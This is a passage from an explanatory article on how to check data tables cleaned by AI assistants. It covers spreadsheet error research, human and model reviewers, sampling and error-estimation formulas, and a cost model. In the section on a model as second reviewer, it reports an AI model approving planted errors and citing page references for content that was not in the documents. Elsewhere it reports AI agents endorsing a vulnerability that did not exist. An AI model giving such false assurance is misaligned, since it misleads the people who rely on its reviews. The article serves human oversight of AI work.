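The Dartmouth audits seem to contradict this result. Powell and his colleagues attributed 43% of the errors they found to software-drawn maps of each spreadsheet's structure and 35% to tests in Spreadsheet Professional. Reading the remaining formulas produced only 18%. But the auditors ran the software first, so any error that a person would also have found was counted as the software's. These percentages are shares of the errors found, not detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. Aurigemma and Panko did not test the mapping functions, and their students' spreadsheets may not resemble those of working professionals.

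The dispute matters to anyone who plants errors to test a reviewer, because the measured detection rate applies to real work only if the planted errors resemble real ones. To test a reviewer of AI-edited tables, the repair company could copy documented failures, such as dates among identifiers, a shifted row or a mislabelled code for missing values. It should include some failures that its automatic checks were not written to catch.

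### Inspection by teams

Software engineers have long assumed that one reader will miss too much. In the 1970s, Michael Fagan developed code inspection, in which a team, typically of three to eight people, examines part of a program. The team first goes through the code together line by line, so that everyone understands what it should do. Each member then searches for errors alone, and the team combines and assesses the findings. According to Panko, each reader's session should last about an hour at most and cover about 100 lines, because people miss more when tired or hurried.

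The method also works on spreadsheets. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%, with the largest gains on the errors that were hardest to find. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of students who had worked alone into every possible group of three, and these groups found an average of 81%. In Panko's teams, too, the gain came only from pooling the different errors that members found. Reviewers can therefore work separately and then combine their lists.

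Team inspection takes a lot of time. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that the students in Panko's experiment took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas. At that pace, the median spreadsheet in the Dartmouth audits, with 105 to 193 unique formulas, would take one person four to seven hours, and a team of three a combined 12 to 22 hours. Aurigemma and Panko put commercial inspections at about 50 hours per person for teams of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total.

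*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites industrial data on code inspection in which teams of three found twice as many errors in the same amount of code when they read fewer than 200 lines an hour. Adding a fourth person helped most when the team read quickly.

Team inspection is practical for the assistant's code and log, but not for a whole table of data. At 100 rows an hour, each reader would need 200 hours to read the repair company's 20,000 jobs, and even at 1,000 rows an hour each would need 20. Reading a 60-line script takes less than an hour, as does reading a list of differences that groups the changes by type.

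### Why reviewers feel sure

People are poor judges of their own error rates. *Spreadsheet Errors* describes an experiment in which students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. When their teacher later asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

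These students were judging spreadsheets they had built, so the result may not apply to people reviewing someone else's work. But Panko sees a similar risk when people check whether results look reasonable. Finding a few errors makes reviewers feel effective, and if they find none, they conclude that the spreadsheet has no errors. Panko recommends doing this check because it takes little effort, but not relying on it alone.

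A clean report from a program can have the same effect. For *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed eight auditors at a large Dutch firm a planned tool that colours risky areas of a spreadsheet. One auditor said, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." The researchers, one of whom founded the company behind the tool, warned that auditors might skip further analysis if it flagged no risks.

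### How people check an assistant's work

Most people who use AI assistants for data work check the results, but often lightly. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who make data visualisations described how they verify a language model's output. Eight looked for visible errors, five made spot checks, and five compared summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Only three compared the output with the raw data, and two read through the code.

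The more popular methods would probably miss the changes to the repair company's table. The filled-in costs look normal and leave the average at 50 euros. A spot check of ten rows from the cleaned copy would most likely include none of the 427 changed cells, and it could not include a dropped row.

Specialists may check more thoroughly when they can see the source. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use an agent called Claude Science on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, but the agent did little to make this easy. None of the 75 charts and pictures it produced were interactive, and four biologists switched to a separate image viewer to look at the data or results. One got a working view only 24 minutes after the first attempt failed. Eight of the ten had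 trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran.

Neither study measured how many errors people missed. Virk and Liu (2025) came closer in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals an AI model's answers to eight analysis tasks, with a plain-language account of what the code had done. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

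They still missed serious flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people did not notice. Most did not notice that the model had ignored holidays and seasons when explaining peaks in sales. Nobody identified variables that the model should have added to the data. As in the spreadsheet experiments, people criticised what was on the page more readily than what was missing.

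In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps, and eight of nine participants noticed the single price. When the researchers added two alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it, although the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. The groups are too small to show which format is better.

The model produced these flaws itself, so they avoid the problem of unrealistic planted errors. But they were flaws of method, and the researchers had corrected the explanations by hand to match the code. A real assistant's explanation may not mention a dropped row, which makes the error harder to find. No published experiment appears to have given professional analysts an AI-edited table with known errors and counted how many they found.

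### Reviewing each step

A user can also review the work while the assistant is doing it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data, writes a formula or makes a decision that affects later steps. It displays the formula and the affected cells, and the user can correct that step without repeating the rest. Before it starts, PISTA lists choices the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

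Sixteen people completed one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They explained PISTA's work significantly more fully than the ordinary agent's. Sessions with PISTA uncovered an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 for the ordinary agent, but the count includes problems that the tool pointed out, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. Participants completed about half of the required subtasks with either agent.

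Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in the work and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their evidence is largely what participants said, and some thought they would have missed certain errors in a finished sheet. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which could reduce the benefit.

Explanations can cause the same problem. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people verify answers an AI model had taken from documents. People were faster with either passages from the source or AI-written explanations than with only the full document. But those given explanations relied more on the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61%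 of the time when it was wrong.

A reviewer could limit this effect by estimating the answer, or at least the number of rows, before reading the assistant's account. Estimating may become harder if assistants do more of the work. Thorne and Collins argue that people will find it harder to inspect spreadsheets when AI generated the formulas and nobody had to understand them, but they offer no measurements.

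### A model as second reviewer

Asking another model to check the work is cheap and quick, but a model can confidently approve a faulty table. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reviewer (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, 2025). One of them had copied information from ten documents into a table, and they asked the model to compare the table with the documents.

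The researchers first gave it the correct table, which it described as accurate, with some suggestions for improvement. They then planted errors and told it to compare the table carefully with the documents. It detected two of 39:

| Planted error | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication dates for ten documents | One error, and nine dates confirmed as correct |
| Wrong type of policy for seven documents | All seven confirmed as correct |
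| Contents of two columns swapped | No error |
| Contents of rows swapped between documents | No error |
| Four random sentences inserted | One error, and three sentences confirmed as correct |

The swaps put wrong content in 40 cells, and the model cited page numbers in the documents when it confirmed that content. It also cited pages for two of the random sentences, which did not come from those documents. These references were useless unless someone opened the cited page, although a page reference normally makes a claim easier to trust.

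The test was small, and the model is now two years old. The researchers also uploaded five documents at a time and asked for everything in one prompt, which probably made the task harder. A current model would very likely do better, so the 5% doesn't indicate current detection rates. Still, a user should plant a few errors before relying on a model's approval, because this model's general verdict on the correct table would have looked like a successful review.

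A model that gives a score instead of a verdict may not measure the damage well, as Laban and colleagues found with the AI judge in DELEGATE-52. A program can compare every cell in a table, so there is little reason to ask a model how similar two versions are.

Models also often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and reports an average of 64.5%, with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Making the model begin its next sentence with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, so the models could have corrected these errors. The models tested are now old, but presenting the work to a new session as someone else's takes little effort and may avoid the problem.

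### Whether a recheck or new evidence does the work

A user who doubts a result may tell the assistant to check it again. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests when this helps. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent a small table and a question, such as which store had the highest revenue. The agent runs a query, and a hidden program alters the result before the agent sees it. For example, the altered result might name Store A instead of Store B but keep the correct amount of $450,000. The table stays intact, so the agent can find the right answer by looking again.

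Agents using GPT-5.4-mini in three harnesses answered 92% to 99% of 118 questions correctly when the results were unaltered. When the program altered the results, accuracy fell to between 59% and 67%.

Tao and Yin then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare ways of checking. The hidden program altered only the first relevant result, so any later query returned correct data.

| Method | Correct answers |
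|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Second attempt from the beginning, without seeing the first answer | 100% |
| Second attempt with instructions to check the first answer | 90% |
| Instructions to check, plus a general checklist | 97% |

The plain second attempt, which included no instruction to check anything, scored best, but the ranking is uncertain because the program that scored the answers sometimes misread them. When two people rescored 20 of the tasks, they found that the instructed check had got all 20 right, the same as the plain second attempt, though the program had counted only 16. Instructions to check therefore had no clear advantage over starting again. All the methods with a second attempt took about 34 to 40 seconds, at least twice the 17 seconds of a single attempt.

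A further experiment by Tao and Yin showed that a second attempt worked because the agent saw new evidence, and that it hardly mattered whether the agent was asked to start again or to review its earlier work. They took 24 questions about public data sets and controlled what the agent saw the second time. With correct data, agents that started again were right in 48 of 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When the program altered all the relevant data again, both methods scored 0 out of 48.

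A check can also fail to correct a wrong answer. In 101 of 1,572 runs where later results might also be altered, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the altered answer. In 78 of those, every check had returned altered data, so the agent had no correct evidence to use. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered data, though it may not have been enough to settle the question.

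The tables had at most 12 rows, and the researchers created the faults, so these percentages don't apply directly to ordinary work. But the results are another reason to recheck an average using the original file rather than the cleaned table, preferably in a new session that doesn't include the first answer.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps only by finding errors the first one missed. Suppose three people each find 63% of the errors, as in Panko's experiment, and their misses are independent. Together they would find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. Panko's teams found 83%, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

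In Anderson's data, only 15% of the participants found the value stored as text, so three of them together would have about a 39% chance of finding it, compared with 82% for one average tool. For the Year 2000 problem, three people would have a 6% chance and one tool 36%. People did better on the omitted variable, which one person had a 58% chance of finding and an average tool 18%. A person and a program that look for different things can therefore find more errors than several people who all read the table the same way.

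AI models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed more often if they came from the same developer or if both were accurate overall. If an assistant drops rows with unreadable dates because that seems a sensible way to clean a table, a second copy of the same model may well approve the change. A model from another developer is a better choice, but the result for accurate models suggests that the best ones may still make many of the same mistakes.

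People and models can make the same errors too. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then while seeing an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate if it matched their own first mistake. Agreement between a reviewer and an assistant is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the reviewer has already seen the assistant's answer.

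Giving each reviewer different evidence can make their reviews less alike. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, did this for a database of material properties that GPT-4o helped extract from scientific papers. In an earlier test, nearly half of the wrong entries were correct numbers in the wrong place, for example under the wrong label, much like the swapped columns that Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved. Rechecking the number alone would not reveal such an error.

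The researchers therefore combined checks of format and source with laws of physics, comparisons between papers, and a statistical model's predictions. People then review the most suspicious values first. In a test where the researchers knew which values were wrong, the combined checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong. On real data, the system's first checks had accepted 112 values from three papers, and 30 of those values were defective. Simple rules, mostly about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30. The other nine were found only because someone had already compiled the correct values by hand.

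## How much to check, and how many errors remain

Few people can compile the correct values for a whole table by hand, so many check only a few rows. How well this works depends on how common the errors are. If one row in ten has an error, a random sample of 50 rows will almost certainly include at least one of them. A sample of the same size from the repair company's table of 20,000 jobs would probably miss all 27 identifiers that became dates.

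### What a spot check can find

If the manager picks n rows at random, each damaged row has a chance of n/20,000 of being in the sample. The chance that all 27 stay out is about (1 − n/20,000)^27, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/20,000)^27

A sample of 50 rows gives 6.5%. For a 95% chance, the manager needs about 2,100 rows, more than a tenth of the table. More common errors need much smaller samples:

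| Error | Rows affected | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in every tenth row | 2,000 | 30 |
| Filled-in costs | 400 | 150 |
| Dropped rows | 150 | 400 |
| Identifiers turned into dates | 27 | 2,100 |

To find filled-in costs and dropped rows, the manager has to draw the sample from the original file and compare each row with the cleaned copy.

The calculation also assumes that the manager recognises every damaged row in the sample. If the manager recognises only 15%, as people did with values stored as text in Anderson's test, the chance of finding any damage in 50 rows falls to about 1%, and the manager would have to check about 14,000 rows for a 95% chance. Sorting the identifier column once works far better because it brings all 27 dates together at the top.

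When errors are rare, a clean sample is weak evidence. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how likely an AI-generated text is to be free of errors after it passes a partial check. If p is the chance before the check and q is the chance that a faulty text passes, the chance afterwards is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose the manager thinks the table is equally likely to have no damaged identifiers or 27. After 50 clean rows, the chance that it has none rises from 50% to only 52%. After 2,100 clean rows, it is 95%.

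A check of fixed size also becomes less informative as the output grows. In Bańka and Chudziak's example, a text contains two false claims and a reviewer checks five claims at random. The reviewer misses both false claims 22% of the time if the text has ten claims, and 88% of the time if it has 80. Their experiments with labelled claims matched the formula behind these figures, but they assumed a reviewer who never makes a mistake, so real checks will be less informative.

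Random sampling is most useful when a person has to judge each item. If the assistant had assigned a fault category to each job from the technicians' notes, for example, the manager could read 200 randomly chosen notes. Ten wrong categories would suggest an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%.

### Looking where errors are likely

If errors are rare, choosing rows by risk works better than choosing them at random. A comparison of the two files lists 427 changed cells. A random 50 of those have about a 97% chance of including a damaged identifier, compared with 6.5% for 50 random rows from the whole table. Other good candidates are the highest costs, dates in unusual formats and branches with many blanks. The manager should still pick some rows at random, because a sample chosen by risk covers only the problems someone expected, and its error rate doesn't apply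 to the rest of the table.

An assistant can help a reviewer choose which items to check by stating its confidence in each one. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much output a reviewer must check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. The tests covered document tasks from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling a balance. Without stated confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all the output. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real filings, the models' confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

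*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, 2026) presents methods that use a confidence score to decide which AI decisions a person should audit. They keep the share of errors that go unaudited below a limit the user sets. This guarantee holds even if the score is poor, although a poor score will probably mean more audits. For data cleaning, the main weakness is that only items the assistant delivers have scores, so a dropped row has none.

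### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

A reviewer who finds 12 errors may have found 60% of 20 errors or 10% of 120. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that one reviewer's counts are not enough to estimate both the number of errors and the detection rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer finds. If the detection rate is known, dividing the number of errors found by that rate gives an estimate of the total.

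The manager can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors, a method called error seeding. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the method to a 1972 report by Mills at IBM. Suppose the manager plants 20 errors in a copy of the table, and a reviewer finds 12 of them along with nine real ones. The detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, so the table probably had about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which six remain. The manager should keep a list of the planted errors and correct the real ones in a version without them.

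Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, which implies 11 to 25 real errors. Planted errors are also usually easier to find than real ones, so the method tends to underestimate the number of real errors. If the reviewer found only 30% of the real errors, the table had 30, and 21 remain.

Known errors can also expose a reviewer that makes useful comments but misses most problems. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on known defects. 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems detected about a third. The model that Stewart-Evans and colleagues tested had a 5% detection rate. At that rate, finding one real error would suggest that the table contains about 20, and finding none would be almost no reassurance.

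### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can produce an estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, the table has 20. The general formula is

total errors ≈ a × b / c

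where a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and c is the number both found. Here it gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives a direct formula for the remainder, (a − c)(b − c) / c, which also gives four.

Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The mathematician George Pólya applied it to proofreading in 1976, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a rigorous theorem for his argument. Gadrich and Katriel show that the two reviewers' totals can be enough for an estimate even if nobody matched the individual errors, provided the totals cover many similar files. Files with more errors tend to raise both totals, and the strength of that link reveals the detection rates. This takes more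 files than matching the errors does.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent and that every error is equally easy to find. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. For example, the table might contain the 20 errors above plus another 20 that neither reviewer can recognise, such as plausible filled-in costs. The reviewers would still find 12 and 10, with six in common, and the formula would still give 20. The true total would be 40, so 24 errors would remain instead of four.

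Underestimates also occurred in practice. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with known errors that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were typically off by 5% to 16%. *hazards of optimal proofreading* gives more extreme examples, in which assuming that all errors are equally easy to find underestimates the number left by factors of 2.5 to 22.

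Two reviewers may still be enough to decide whether the table needs another check. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, point out that a wrong estimate can lead to the right decision. If reviewers find 20 of 30 errors, they have found 67%. An estimate of only 24 errors would put that share at 83%, but both figures pass a requirement of 57%. In their simulations, the best version for two reviewers was one by Chapman:

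(a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

This gives about 19 in the example. It also works when the reviewers found no errors in common, which would make the simpler formula divide by zero. Because of the blind spots, the manager should treat the result as a minimum.

AI reviewers need particular caution because they may share many blind spots. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that unanimously endorsed a software vulnerability that did not exist. In another project, reviewers from a different model family found faults in three of 19 proposed fixes that models from the original family had approved. If two copies of one model report nearly the same errors, the formula will give a low estimate of how many remain, even though the overlap may only reflect the similarity of the copies.

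### Checking a small part thoroughly

The manager can also choose a small random subset and check every value in it against an outside source. If a comparison of 200 jobs with their invoices finds six wrong costs, the estimated error rate is 3%, or about 600 jobs in the whole table, with a 95% interval of about 220 to 1,280 jobs. If the ordinary review had found two of those six errors, its detection rate would be about a third, though six errors are too few for a precise figure.

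This method assumes that the subset resembles the rest of the table and that the thorough check finds everything. It covers even errors that look completely normal, because the invoices show the correct cost. At a minute per invoice, checking 200 jobs takes more than three hours.

If the n items in the subset have no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. For 200 clean rows, that is 1.5%, or 300 rows in the table. *VeRA* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI-generated variants of mathematics problems. Experts checked 209 variants and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 1.4%. But variants of the same problem share a program that calculates the answer, so they may all be right or wrong together. Counting each family of variants once leaves 149 items and raises the limit to 2.0%. The same issue arises in a table if one faulty rule changed many rows.

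Bradley and McDaid propose combining the results of a partial check with the error rate the reviewer already expects. For three spreadsheets, they started with an expected rate of 5%, weighted as if they had already checked 100 formulas and found five errors, and updated it after each new formula. A company could stop checking once it was, for example, 95% sure that the error rate in the remaining formulas was below 5%. One spreadsheet reached that point after about 100 formulas, but another ended at only 20% certainty, so it needed more testing or a rebuild. They checked formulas in order but suggest choosing them at random in future, because neighbouring formulas may share errors.

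### Combining checks that find different errors

If two checks have detection rates p₁ and p₂ and their misses are independent, together they find

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies this formula to AI-assisted work and calculates that two checks, each finding 55% of errors, would together find about 80%. For values stored as text, Anderson's participants found 15% of errors and an average tool found 82%. One person and one tool would therefore find 1 − 0.85 × 0.18, or 85%. The escape rate falls from 85% with the person alone to 15% with both, mostly because of the tool.

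The person contributes more on other errors, such as a variable missing from a formula. The next table applies the calculation to both kinds of error, again assuming independence:

| Reviewers | Value stored as text | Variable left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 28% | 82% |
| Two different tools | 97% | 33% |
| One person and one tool | 85% | 66% |

Each pair of similar reviewers does best on one kind of error but misses at least two-thirds of the other. The mixed pair finds most of both. The 85% assumes that the person and the tool find errors independently. If the tool also found everything the person found, the figure would fall to 82%, so the assumption needs testing with planted errors.

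A person and a program tend to find different errors, so using both catches more. But because they find few of the same errors, the two-reviewer formula gives a total that is too high. The manager should compare two people's findings to estimate the total number of errors, and combine a person with a program to reduce that number.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

How much checking is worthwhile depends on what a missed error would cost, whether anyone could reverse it, and how many later reports or calculations would use the data. The time spent checking also has to be less than the time the assistant saves. A simple comparison is

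net time saved = time the assistant saved − time spent checking − (chance of an unnoticed error × time lost if it happens)

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes a similar comparison by calculating a break-even point. If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks than a person working alone, it is worth using only if an error is less harmful than losing 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. The calculation counts only the extra errors because people make mistakes too.

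Underestimating the error rate can lead a reviewer to check too little and miss errors. Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 draft financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. The experiment involved one model with costs written into its instructions, so people may respond differently.

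Suppose the repair company's manager would need four hours to clean the table and calculate the averages by hand, and the assistant reduces this to 20 minutes, saving 220 minutes. One such job in ten contains a harmful change. If nobody notices it, staff will spend nine hours matching the 27 invoices and 24 hours correcting 12 monthly reports that reuse the table, a total of 33 hours. If the company has also overwritten its only original, it will have to rebuild the records, which brings the total to 330 hours.

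The table assumes that counts and sorting find 80% of the harmful changes, and that each later check finds 60% of those left. All of these figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to fix the changes found.

| Checks | Total checking time | Chance of an unnoticed change | Net minutes saved, original kept | Net minutes saved, original lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 min | 10% | 22 | −1,760 |
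| Counts and sorting | 5 min | 2% | 175 | −181 |
| Also reading the script and list of changes | 50 min | 0.8% | 154 | 12 |
| Also an independent recalculation | 110 min | 0.32% | 104 | 47 |

If the original is kept, five minutes of automatic checks preserve most of the time saved by using the assistant, and the later checks take more time than they are expected to save. If the manager needed the averages only for an informal meeting, where a mistake would waste half an hour, the expected loss without any checks would be three minutes, so even the five-minute check would take longer than the time it could be expected to save.

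The 10% is the least certain figure, but the case for the first check depends little on it. With 33 hours at stake, that check is worth doing if at least about one job in 320 contains a harmful change. Under Lijo's rule of about 3/q clean audits, where q is the acceptable error rate, the company would need roughly 950 clean jobs of the same kind to show that it could skip the check.

If the original is lost, the assistant saves time only when the manager also reads the script, and the recalculation becomes worthwhile too. Keeping a copy of the original takes about a minute and reduces the possible loss from 330 hours to 33, so the manager should do that before spending time on any further review.
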